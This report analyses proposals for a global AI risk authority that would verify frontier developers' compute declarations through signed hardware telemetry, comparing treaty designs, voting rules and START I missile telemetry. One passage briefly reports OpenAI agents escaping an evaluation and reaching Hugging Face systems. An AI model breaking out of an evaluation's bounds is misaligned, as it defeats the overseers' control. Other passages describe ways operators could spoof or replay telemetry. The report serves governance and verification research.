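# Proposals for a Global AI Risk Authority with Telemetry-Attestation Duties for Frontier Systems

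## What a global AI risk authority with telemetry duties would be

A global AI risk authority with telemetry-attestation duties would be an international body that requires developers of the most capable AI systems to send it signed, machine-generated records of how they use their computing hardware. It would compare those records with the developers' declarations. No such body exists. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, places the international proposals for controlling AI computing power "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, writes that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work.

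Calls for such an authority have multiplied since. Around 400 scientists asked for an international oversight body in October, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. A month earlier, 22 political leaders had urged UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification. Their statement does not create an agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) makes clear. The UN General Assembly will discuss responsible AI at an informal plenary on 15 December 2026. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists who would have the power to enforce anything among the questions still open.

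The authority's design combines proposals that were not written to fit together. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) splits any international AI agreement into three components: the rules, an institution that enforces them, and the technical mechanisms that check compliance. Most published work covers only one or two. That paper covers the mechanisms and leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out how one state could check another's declarations about large-scale AI, but not which organisation should do the checking. Proposals for an international AI agency supply the institution. The combined design has a rule that large developers must declare their plans and send telemetry, national regulators with an authority above them, and data centres that sign their own records. A critic can reject any one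 of these three components and keep the others.

### The basic terms

A frontier system is one of the most capable AI models of its time, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Since "most capable" is hard to write into law, legislators tend to rely on the amount of computation used to train a model. This is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

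Nearly all of that arithmetic happens on AI chips, which are processors built for the purpose, such as NVIDIA's H100 and H200. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 AI chips at one site, each assumed to sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in total. At that rate it would pass the EU line in just under three days and the old American line in 29. An agreement can also set its line by speed, in FLOP per second. The cluster would then fall under the rules on the day it started up, whatever it was used for.

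It matters what a data center's chips are doing because the same chips can train an AI model or run one. In training, the chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure the error and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. In use, which engineers call inference, they run the finished model to answer requests. A company might train a chatbot for three months and then serve customers from the same building. The *Summary* of verification research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, points out that most chips that can run a model can also train one. Somebody therefore has to check a company's claim that its chips only serve customers.

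Telemetry is the set of measurements that machines record automatically while they run. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, taken once a second: processor activity, memory activity, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates of data flowing in and out. These readings don't include the code, the weights or the training data. Ansari notes that data centres already keep similar records for billing and fraud detection. On the invented cluster, the nine readings would come to about 78 billion numbers a day, which is one good reason for a data centre to send a summary and keep the full log on site.

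An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement about a machine's identity, state or activity that another party can check. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, defines the usual terms. An "Attester" (here, a chip) produces "Evidence" about itself, a "Verifier" appraises the Evidence, and a "Relying Party" decides what to do with the result. In one example, a bank's computers refuse to interact with a machine that cannot show it is in a good state. The whole scheme depends on a root of trust, the small protected part of the chip that holds its signing key.

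NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service already offers telemetry and attestation as separate functions. As NVIDIA describes it, a small program on each server streams readings of power, temperature, utilisation and faults to the company's cloud. Daily or on demand, the chip also signs measurements of its own configuration, and an NVIDIA server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The signature covers the chip's identity and whether anyone has tampered with its firmware, but not what the chip has been doing. A telemetry attestation, meaning a signed record of telemetry submitted as evidence for a stated claim, would have to extend the signature to that activity. NVIDIA also presents the service as opt-in, something customers install for their own benefit, whereas the authority would impose a legal duty.

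A declaration is correct if what the developer declared is true, and complete if the developer left out nothing it should have declared. Baker and colleagues define completeness as having no undeclared large clusters and no undeclared large-scale uses of known ones. If the owner of the invented cluster reports 90 days of training and the chips did train for 90 days, the report is correct. If the owner also has a second building that it never mentioned, the same report is incomplete, and checking the first building will not reveal the omission. Telemetry helps far more with checking correctness than with checking completeness. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster as evidence for checking declared uses, but places undeclared computing resources fully outside its scope. Nuclear inspectors faced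 the same difference. They began by checking the correctness of states' reports, and according to an article from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), completeness cannot be settled without a high level of cooperation from the state.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose the developer that runs the hypothetical cluster wants to train a new model. It first files a plan to use 100,000 chips at one named site for 90 days, for a total of about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Once training begins, each chip takes its readings every second.

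At the end of each week the data centre produces a signed summary of how many chips ran, for how long, at what estimated rate and on what kind of work. It stores the underlying log so that an auditor can later ask for any hour of it. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same way of collecting data in a large router, where each component produces its own Evidence and one lead device gathers it and passes it to the outside checker.

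The summary goes to the national regulator, which enforces the duty within its state. The regulator confirms that the signature belongs to a registered site and forwards the summary to the authority. It goes through the regulator because the state, not the authority, has legal power over the company.

The authority then compares the summary with the plan. For the fifth week, the plan implies 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. The summary shows 1.9 × 10²⁵, all of it from 80,000 chips, while the other 20,000 ran something that resembles inference. The plan does not explain this. The developer may have been testing an unfinished version of the model, or a network fault may have kept part of the cluster out of the run and the developer used the idle chips to serve customers. The 20,000 chips may instead have been training a second model disguised as inference, and at full rate they would pass 10²⁵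 FLOP in under fifteen days.

The authority then asks for clarification, which Baker and colleagues put first among the responses to an ambiguous finding, ahead of focused investigations and well ahead of penalties. The regulator passes the question to the developer, which answers that its engineers borrowed the chips for the whole of that week, and no longer, to test an interim version. The authority can check this answer against the stored log. The inference-like pattern should start and stop on the dates given, and the chips should then rejoin the main run. If both happened, the authority amends the plan and closes the question. If the pattern continued for three weeks, the authority has a reason to investigate.

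### Why a written self-report is not enough

Under self-reporting, by contrast, an employee fills in a form stating that the run used 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator cannot tell from the form whether the figure is accurate, and would never learn about the 20,000 stray chips. Ansari finds that the EU act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all rely on self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

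The fullest statement of the alternative from inside the UN system is *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board that gives the views of the Board's independent scientists, not those of the UN. The brief defines verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". Even an honest self-report falls short of that definition, because the party that attests is the party that acted. On self-reporting, the brief says only that it "does not replace the need for external oversight and verification", and leaves the supporting argument to the literature it cites. The concern is still easy to follow, because the brief is about major powers that treat frontier AI as a national security priority, and a rival government has little reason to accept a company's word.

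The Board lists four routes to verification: human audits, software that keeps audit trails, hardware mechanisms, and whistleblower protection. The reporting system it sketches is close to the first half of the walk-through above. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and their computing suppliers would confirm the notice before granting access. The Board considers this technically feasible. It is much less sure about hardware that rival states could rely on. The expert estimates it gathered for such hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. The Board accepts that a scheme might have to start with audit trails or self-reports while the hardware matures.

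The objection to self-reports also applies in part to telemetry, because the developer may own the chips, the building and the software that collects the readings. Gargiulo (2026) warns in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could spoof a chip's built-in readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari's results for owner-operated hardware assume that the operator cannot switch off or alter the readings, or feed in invented ones. If the operator can do any of these things, the authority is still relying on a self-report, even though the readings are signed.

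### What telemetry can and cannot show

If the readings from a declared cluster are genuine, they can establish which hardware is reporting, through a signed identity, and when the chips worked, through timestamps. Signal delay gives a rough location, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds, round trip, cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers narrows the area. MIRI cautions that an attacker who extracts the chip's key could fake the location. Activity counters, which the H100 already contains, show how much work the chips did, with power consumption as a cross-check.

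The fifth is the rough type of work, for which the evidence is recent. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories, distinguished training from all other activity with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of NVIDIA chip. Gargiulo measured a single H200's power draw with an external probe and distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, on AI models not used to train the classifier. Both results are encouraging, but the experiments were small, and Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines held eight chips. A 2% error rate, applied chip by chip to the invented cluster, would mislabel about 2,000 chips. Pooling readings from chips that work on the same job should reduce that number, but neither study tested this at a similar scale. For now, a reading of "probably training" can justify further inquiry but is too unreliable to settle the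 matter.

None of this shows whether a model is safe. Two training runs on the invented cluster with the same size and schedule could produce almost identical readings even if one included biological sequence data that the rules forbid, because the nine counters measure the amount of computation, not its content. That amount is informative up to a point, since the most capable models tend to have the largest training runs. But MIRI calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and Baker and colleagues warn that a rule such as "trained with fewer than X FLOP" may miss the harm its drafters had in mind. Better instruments inside the model would not help much at present either. The Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliably to an outside party.

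A model's conduct after training is just as hard to detect through telemetry. When OpenAI agents escaped an evaluation in July 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, telemetry from OpenAI's chips would probably have looked like ordinary inference. The authority would need tests of the model itself to judge its safety, and MIRI regards the science of such tests as still in its early stages. The authority could use telemetry to determine when a test is due, because it shows that a training run of a certain size has finished at a certain site.

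## Choosing the form of the authority

Some body has to receive the weekly summaries from the hypothetical cluster. Several published designs describe one that could, although they focus on safety standards, chip exports or a ban on dangerous training rather than telemetry. They differ most in how much power governments would hand over. The mildest is a panel that writes scientific reports. In the strictest, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve a large training run before it began.

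### The published designs

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, mapped the options in July 2023. They list eight functions that an international body might perform, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and group them into four institutional models:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would establish a scientific position on risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
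- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, run as a public-private partnership, would give poorer societies access to advanced systems.
- An AI Safety Project would gather researchers and give them computing power and models to study, much as CERN does for particle physics.

Only the governance organisation could oversee a telemetry duty. Even for that body, Ho and colleagues mark compliance monitoring as a "maybe" when the goal is safe development, and as a "yes" only when the goal is to manage rivalry between states.

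A month later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed one version of that organisation, an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies. To be certified, a state would have to write the agreed minimum standards into law and show that it can enforce them. The model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which audits each state's aviation oversight and publishes the results. ICAO doesn't ground planes itself, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if its oversight falls short of ICAO standards. Certified states would likewise refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips.

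Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows from nuclear governance instead. His International AI Agency would combine control and promotion, as the IAEA does, by setting safeguards, monitoring companies and data centres, and promoting access to AI. A linked Secure Chips Agreement would be the counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its members would export large quantities of the newest AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, starting with national testing institutes, followed by common standards, remote monitoring, and finally trial inspections.

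*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives the central role to those national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models. The institutes would set a computing threshold, audit the models above it and judge whether the risk is acceptable. The paper's abstract gives this network "authority to pause development", but under the detailed provisions states would have to impose any pause.

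Two proposals are written as draft treaties. One of them, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would require states to ban any system above a computing limit, whether civilian or military, and to report where their large concentrations of AI hardware are. The draft does not create an agency, but it commits states to negotiate one in good faith.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a MIRI paper, describes its proposed institutions and procedures in much more detail. The agreement is meant to halt development towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General. States would bring all but small groups of AI chips into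 declared, monitored facilities within 120 days and send the technical body an updated register every 90 days. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist.

| Design | Members | Organs | Powers | Means of compliance | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: governance organisation | Left open; states, perhaps with firms and civil society | Left open | Set standards, assist states, possibly monitor | Left open | Not specified |
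| Trager and colleagues: International AI Organization | Any state; a small group may start | Governing board, certification arm, optional monitoring service | Certify states | Import and export bans against uncertified states | No; data centres report frontier training to national regulators |
| Belfield: International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Probably US allies, without China | Agency plus a separate chip agreement | Set safeguards, monitor, later inspect | Access to the newest chips | Closest: usage reports and remote cryptographic checks |
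| Scholefield and colleagues: conditional treaty | Must include the US and China | Network of national safety institutes | Set thresholds, audit, call for a pause | States enforce; trade and shared benefits attract members | Partly; cloud providers report computing use |
| Miotti: compute cap treaty | Open to all states | Yearly conference; agency to follow | States ban and regulate | National enforcement; suspicions go to the UN Security Council | No; states report their hardware |
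| Scher and colleagues: US-China-led coalition | US and China first, then as many as possible | Executive Council, technical body | Approve, inspect, pause, prohibit | On-site inspectors, chip controls, sanctions and stronger measures | Later; inspectors on site first |

None of the six contains the full duty described earlier, in which a developer sends signed machine records to an international body. Belfield comes closest, suggesting that auditors of the largest data centres receive continuous, anonymised usage reports and send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. He lists attestation as one possible feature of future chips. Scher and colleagues also want chips that can report on themselves, but think remote attestation is at an early stage. Citing earlier work, they estimate that chips need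 two to five more years of development before they could withstand a state that cheats in secret. Until then, they would place inspectors on site.

### A duty on states or on firms

The binding designs all place the treaty duty on states, which then pass laws that bind companies. They have little alternative, because governments have the courts and the police. The main choice is whether the authority deals with companies at all. Belfield would let his agency monitor firms and computing clusters directly, while Trager and colleagues would normally have theirs audit national regulators. Belfield describes these options as points on a spectrum.

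The main argument for having an international authority oversee national regulators rather than firms is that it protects technical secrets. Anyone who examines a frontier system closely enough to judge its safety will learn something about how to build one. Trager and colleagues think leaks would be likely if an international body scrutinised the most advanced firms, so they leave that work to the home government. A national regulator can also act faster than a body that has to refer violations to the UN Security Council.

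This arrangement fails when the regulator is weak or favors its national champion. A government that treats its leading laboratory as a strategic asset has a strong incentive to overlook violations, and the authority would see only the regulator's account. Also, to punish one developer for one false report, the authority would have to shut a whole country's AI industry out of certified markets. That threat is credible against a small exporter but much less so against the United States.

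An authority that deals directly with firms avoids relying on a weak regulator, but it could demand records that a developer's own government has ordered the developer to keep secret. Trager and colleagues consider a related option in which leading states or the organisation would monitor foreign firms as a condition of trade. They expect this extraterritorial use of law to be controversial and warn that it could make certification less attractive.

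Signed telemetry allows a compromise that paper reports don't, in which the regulator keeps its legal power over the company and the global authority does not have to trust the regulator's copy of the record. If the data centre signs the record, the regulator can forward or withhold it but cannot alter it without breaking the signature. This protection fails if the regulator helps the developer falsify the readings before anyone signs them. For states with no capable regulator, Trager and colleagues propose monitoring as a service, in which the organisation would examine firms at the state's request and the state would impose any penalties. They quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to those of an elevator company. Passengers would put less faith in a sign saying that the building's owner had done the inspection.

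The proposals also differ on whether the authority should cover military AI. Trager and colleagues cover only civilian AI because they expect military agreements to take longer, while Scholefield and colleagues and Miotti include military development. If the authority covered only civilian AI, a government could move the hypothetical cluster to its defence ministry and stop reporting. A civilian agreement is easier to negotiate, but it leaves out the computing that rival governments would worry about most.

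### Who belongs

Universal membership has the strongest claim to legitimacy. A model trained in one country can cause harm in any other, and states outside the arrangement could offer themselves as havens for developers who want to avoid it. But a universal body would take longer to set up and might be too divided to act. Trager and colleagues point out that the permanent members of the Security Council had a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which helped the IAEA. Their interests in AI regulation diverge more.

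A club of allies could start sooner. Its members would share secrets more readily and would accept each other's word on matters they could not share. Belfield considers such a club the likely outcome and thinks China would probably stay out because of general antagonism with the United States, its objections to American chip export controls, and Western fears of espionage.

A club collects telemetry from the countries whose telemetry its members need least. Britain, for example, is not very worried about a secret American training run. A club could not reassure the United States and China about each other's training runs. It could still check its own companies' claims and work out the technical standards, which is a fair reason to begin with one.

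Scher and colleagues begin with the United States and China. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The agreement therefore needs both countries at the start and nearly every other country soon after. Two governments can amend an agreement faster than 190 can, but the arrangement also depends entirely on their relations. A dispute over something else, such as Taiwan, could quickly paralyse the council. Taiwan also makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign as a state. The paper suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which IAEA inspectors work there through a three-way agreement with the United States.

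These routes can follow one another. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group start while wider talks continue, partly because the group gives its members an alternative if the talks stall. Scholefield and colleagues also describe a framework convention, a treaty that states general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who favour this form for AI, advise listing the protocols and their deadlines at the outset to keep the convention from staying vague. For telemetry, the convention could oblige members to make large data centres verifiable, and a protocol could specify the records once the hardware is ready.

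### What the authority may do

A telemetry authority needs, at minimum, the power to collect telemetry. States give up little by granting this power, and a record of who trained which systems, and where, has some value even if nobody can act on it immediately. But an authority with no other power cannot check whether a signed record is true.

Inspection closes part of that gap. Belfield would let inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment, but not inspect the rest of the building. That suits a telemetry regime well, because inspectors only need to verify the equipment that monitors the computing.

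A licensing power would let the authority act before training instead of after it. Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres. Data centres would then have to turn away unlicensed developers. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve a training run of a certain size in writing. Runs above a higher limit would be banned, unless the technical body made an exception for a use it considered safe, such as medical technology. A licence also implies that the body issuing it knows what is safe. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. If the authority licensed a model that later caused a disaster, it would lose much of its standing, and the developer would cite the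 licence in its own defence.

Mistakes in using the power to stop a run would do the most harm. If the authority halted the hypothetical cluster over a misread signal, and the chips rent for an assumed $2 an hour each, the owner would lose $4.8 million a day in idle computing. If the authority hesitated over a real danger, the run might finish before it acted. Scholefield and colleagues would have institutes judge the risk and states decide whether to act, which keeps the decision with elected governments but lets each of them delay. The technical body in the Scher draft could order a pause itself, but either great power could veto it.

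Collection and inspection seem the right initial powers for an authority built on telemetry, because telemetry can justify a closer look at a model but cannot establish whether it is safe. The authority could pass its findings to national regulators, who can already stop a company under their own law.

### One inspection request, two councils

How useful the power to inspect is depends on the rule for using it. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical cluster has put up a second building 40 kilometres away without declaring it. Another member state gives the authority thermal satellite images showing that the building gives off as much heat as a large data centre. The authority has no telemetry from the building because none of the chips there report to anyone. Its staff ask the council for permission to inspect.

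The council in this invented case has 15 members. The host state, a great power, votes no, as do two of its allies. Two other states abstain, and the remaining ten vote yes.

In the first version of the council, the host is one of five great powers with a veto. It vetoes the measure, which would have failed even if the other 14 members had voted yes. The staff file the images. The host has broken no rule by refusing, because the authority never made a formal demand.

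The second version has no vetoes and requires two-thirds of all members, or ten votes out of 15. The request passes with exactly ten. Even then, no majority can force a great power to let the inspectors in. But a refusal would now breach a treaty duty, with the date and the vote on record, and members that export chips would have grounds to reconsider the next shipment.

The vetoes would matter much less if the building stood in a small country with no powerful allies, because both councils would then approve the inspection. A council with vetoes would therefore inspect small states freely but great powers only with their consent, even though most frontier training takes place in the great powers.

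Great powers still have an argument for the veto. The building might be a metal smelter, and the ten states that voted yes might include several that want to see inside a competitor's laboratory. Trager and colleagues expect some governments to use monitoring for this purpose. They also note that powerful states may not join without extra influence, and they list weighted votes, permanent seats and decisions by consensus as ways to provide it.

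Weighted voting can give a single state a veto in practice. Because requests need a two-thirds majority, any state with more than a third of the votes can block every one. For example, if votes were allocated by share of the world's AI chips and the host owned 40% of them, the other 14 members would have only 60% of the votes. Permanent seats guarantee the leading countries a voice, as the IAEA's board does for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, without giving them a veto.

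Scher and colleagues propose a two-member council that approves challenge inspections by consensus, so either member could block one. Their draft partly compensates for this by keeping inspectors at declared facilities and letting each power continue to use its own satellites and intelligence services. But neither measure would get inspectors into an undeclared site if the host country objected.

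A better rule might reverse the default, so that an inspection goes ahead unless ten members vote to stop it. The host in the example has three votes against the inspection and would need seven more. A state could then easily harass a rival by filing weak requests, so the authority would need some way to screen them. Even so, the rule suits a system in which telemetry provides no information about undeclared sites, although it is the rule great powers would be least likely to accept.

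### Who may change the technical rules

Any rules the founders write will go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. A fixed limit on computing would therefore allow steadily more capable models. After three years, a developer within the limit could build a model that would have taken 27 times as much computing when the limit was set.

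Miotti's draft has the parties review the limit in Geneva at least once a year. If the threefold estimate holds, the rule could drift by a factor of three between meetings, and the article on revisions doesn't specify how many states must agree to a change. One group of researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues argues for revising such limits as often as every couple of months, which would keep the drift to about 20%, but no diplomatic conference meets that often. Scholefield and colleagues would leave revisions to the safety institutes, and note that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and a vetoed Californian bill all gave the task to an official or agency.

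Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General could change computing limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The computing required ordinarily drifts by only about 10% in 30 days, so this power matters mainly for sudden jumps. The paper gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the computing required by a factor of about seven in a single step. The weakness is that if either great power objects, the old limit returns after 30 days even though the new technique still exists.

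Delegation could leave states bound by duties they never agreed to, written by officials whom developers regularly lobby. Decisions should therefore be divided by their consequences. Staff could decide which readings a new generation of chips must report and how the chips sign them, since few governments would have a view on either. Changes to which developers are covered should go to the council because they affect national interests. MIRI-style temporary changes would cover emergencies, but they could only tighten the rules, since an emergency power to relax them would encourage lobbying.

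### Staff, laboratory and money

Accascina's complaint that no multilateral body has staff able to examine a laboratory's work applies to every design here. Most people who understand large training runs work for the companies that do them, which pay far more than an international civil service.

Trager and colleagues suggest that the governing body elect staff for limited terms, with quotas to ensure that every region is represented. This would help the organisation's legitimacy but probably hurt its expertise, because the best engineers are unevenly distributed across regions and rarely run for election. They also think that a permanent secretariat independent of the members makes an organisation more credible and effective. The MIRI draft gives its Director-General a four-year term, renewable once, and lets the Executive Council recall the Director-General. Because the council acts by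 consensus, the United States and China would both have to agree to a recall, but either could block a second term, which gives a Director-General who wants one good reason to avoid antagonising either government.

National institutes are another source of people. Scholefield and colleagues would use the testers that governments already employ, which avoids building a new body. But an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so other institutes would have to accept its results. Marta Ziosi and others, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, recommend regional institutes to support states without their own.

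A telemetry authority would need its own laboratory, though perhaps not a large one. It would have to buy each new type of AI chip, run known workloads and check whether the readings match those workloads. It would also have to do this with thousands of chips at once, a scale that the published experiments did not reach. Miotti proposes a more ambitious laboratory that would study how to control very powerful AI. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument that this kind of research would help an international body attract talent, but Ho and colleagues worry that their AI Safety Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

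Under the MIRI draft, the members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget and set the scale of contributions. While the council has only two members, either could cripple the authority by paying late. Dues from every member state would spread that risk, as would a fee on each new AI chip. Revenue from a chip fee would also grow with the authority's workload, but the fee would give the authority a financial interest in more chips being made and leave it partly dependent on the industry it monitors.

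Industry influence is hard to keep out. Two of the twelve people behind the certification proposal worked at Microsoft, and Ho and colleagues include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This shows how small the pool of experts is, though it doesn't discredit either paper. Trager and colleagues call capture by industry an ever-present concern for standards bodies, and point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Its assembly has environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so timber companies cannot outvote everyone else. The same structure could work for an advisory assembly on AI, but it would be a poor way to decide on inspections, because rival governments will insist on voting for themselves.

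### Rewards for joining

A state that joins takes on costs and exposes its companies to scrutiny, so most of the designs offer something in return. Belfield's design offers access to chips. New generations make old chips uncompetitive within a few years at most, so a state cannot become independent by stockpiling them and has to keep buying. The suppliers are in a handful of countries, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those countries agree, other states have a reason to comply.

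A hypothetical importing country owns 20,000 chips and has ordered 80,000 more. If the agency finds that the country's regulator is not checking reports, the suppliers hold back the order. The 20,000 chips keep running, so the penalty does nothing about present misuse. But the country loses its future as a centre of AI, which is a serious loss for a government that has staked its economic plans on becoming one, such as that of the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. Belfield admits that such countries might resent the terms, and that controls encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries.

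Trager and colleagues rely on markets as well. Each certified state would have to adopt the import and export restrictions as a condition of its own certificate. States normally hope that others will punish a violator, but these penalties would be automatic, and states would have to organise to prevent them. They cite a study which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. However, the arrangement depends on its largest markets staying in. If one of them left, others could follow, and the automatic penalties would break down. Customs officers will also find it harder to stop software than ships or aircraft.

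For countries with little AI industry to lose, shared benefits may matter more than access to chips. Ho and colleagues' Collaborative would offer them access to advanced systems, but models with beneficial uses may also help someone build a weapon, and access achieves little without electricity, training and reliable internet. Miotti's draft promises only good-faith cooperation on sharing, which is too vague for governments to budget for. Technical help is more concrete. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives, ahead of joint research.

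This does little for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States does not need anyone's permission to buy American-designed chips. China wants them, and Belfield argues that his agreement would at least give it a path to looser export controls. But he also expects the agency to start without China, which would then have no obvious way to earn the compliance finding required to get the chips. Each country could instead gain a view of the other's training runs, but only from an authority that includes them both.

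## What existing monitoring regimes show

Governments already exchange machine-recorded data about activities they would rather keep private. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other recordings of their missile tests. Sensors around the world record the tremors of possible nuclear explosions, many nuclear plants operate under seals and cameras, and merchant ships transmit their positions several times a day. None of these regimes measures computation, so they are only partly comparable to AI monitoring.

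*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) draws lessons for AI from five security agreements on nuclear material, missiles, chemical weapons, biological weapons and arms exports. It concludes that verification is essential. Its best evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections and relies on states to share information voluntarily. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the convention, until defectors exposed the programme. Five cases can't prove a general rule, and the Soviet case mainly shows that promises alone are weak. It doesn't show how much monitoring instruments add, and the evidence from regimes that use them is mixed.

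### Missile telemetry under START I

START I limited the long-range nuclear missiles of the United States and the Soviet Union. During a flight test, instruments on a missile measure its acceleration, its temperatures and the times at which its stages separate, and a transmitter broadcasts these readings, called telemetry, to receivers. The US State Department's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010) explains that START I needed this data because it restricted features such as throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry, which analysts could monitor better with telemetry. A motor with a given thrust accelerates a heavier load more slowly, so analysts can calculate the mass from the thrust and acceleration.

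Article X of the *START I Treaty* (text from the Nuclear Threat Initiative) required the side testing a missile to broadcast all its measurements. It could not encrypt them, jam them, send them in a narrow beam or store them in a capsule instead. The *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, published by the US State Department, also required it to hand over tapes of the broadcast within 65 days, with the information needed to decode them. If the recipient found the tapes incomplete or unreadable, the testing side had 45 days to explain or send new copies.

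The testing side chose what to measure, which could have been a serious loophole. But whatever else it chose to record, it had to give the other side an acceleration profile with at least five values per second, precise to 0.1 metres per second squared wherever possible.

Each side could encrypt or encapsulate data on up to eleven missile tests a year, within narrow limits. Encryption was allowed only for retired types of missile and for two tests a year of one current type. It could cover only data from the front section, which carries the warheads, after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. Readings from the missile's stages always had to be sent unencrypted. Encapsulation was allowed only for the part of re-entry when hot gas blocks radio signals, with one exception for an old American missile.

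The protocol required no seal or signature on the tapes. The US State Department's *Provision of Tapes and Data Associated with the Analysis of Telemetric Information* allowed the testing country to supply copies in place of originals. Anyone can edit a copy, so the tape was poor evidence by itself. But the other country could record the unencrypted broadcast with its own receivers and compare it with the tape. To forge the data, the testing country would have had to broadcast false readings during the flight and keep them consistent with the radar data.

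Russia supplied the equipment that America's National Security Agency used to process Russian telemetry tapes, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cold War Telemetry Processing Unit*. If either side adopted tapes that needed different equipment, it had to demonstrate them at least 30 days before first using them in a test. Only the two governments saw the data, because the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* barred each side from publishing the other's.

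The exchange covered only flight tests, so the treaty relied on satellites and inspectors to count missiles in silos and missiles leaving factories. Within its scope, the exchange seems to have worked well. Wasil and colleagues report that the two countries settled their START I disputes through diplomatic channels and a joint commission.

A training run on the hypothetical cluster would produce no broadcast for a rival to record. Satellites could detect its heat and the grid operator could meter its electricity, but almost everything else known about the run would come from the building's owner. The authority would therefore have to build the kind of independent record that missile analysts got by intercepting broadcasts from missiles in flight. It would also have weaker science to work with, because the relation between power draw and type of computation is a statistical pattern that a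 developer could blur by changing its software, whereas the relation between thrust, mass and acceleration is the same for every missile.

### How the exchange shrank and stopped

START I expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, came into force in February 2011. It limited warheads and launchers but did not restrict the development of new missile types, so neither side needed telemetry to check compliance. The two governments still exchanged telemetry as a gesture of openness, but on a smaller scale, for up to five launches a year on each side.

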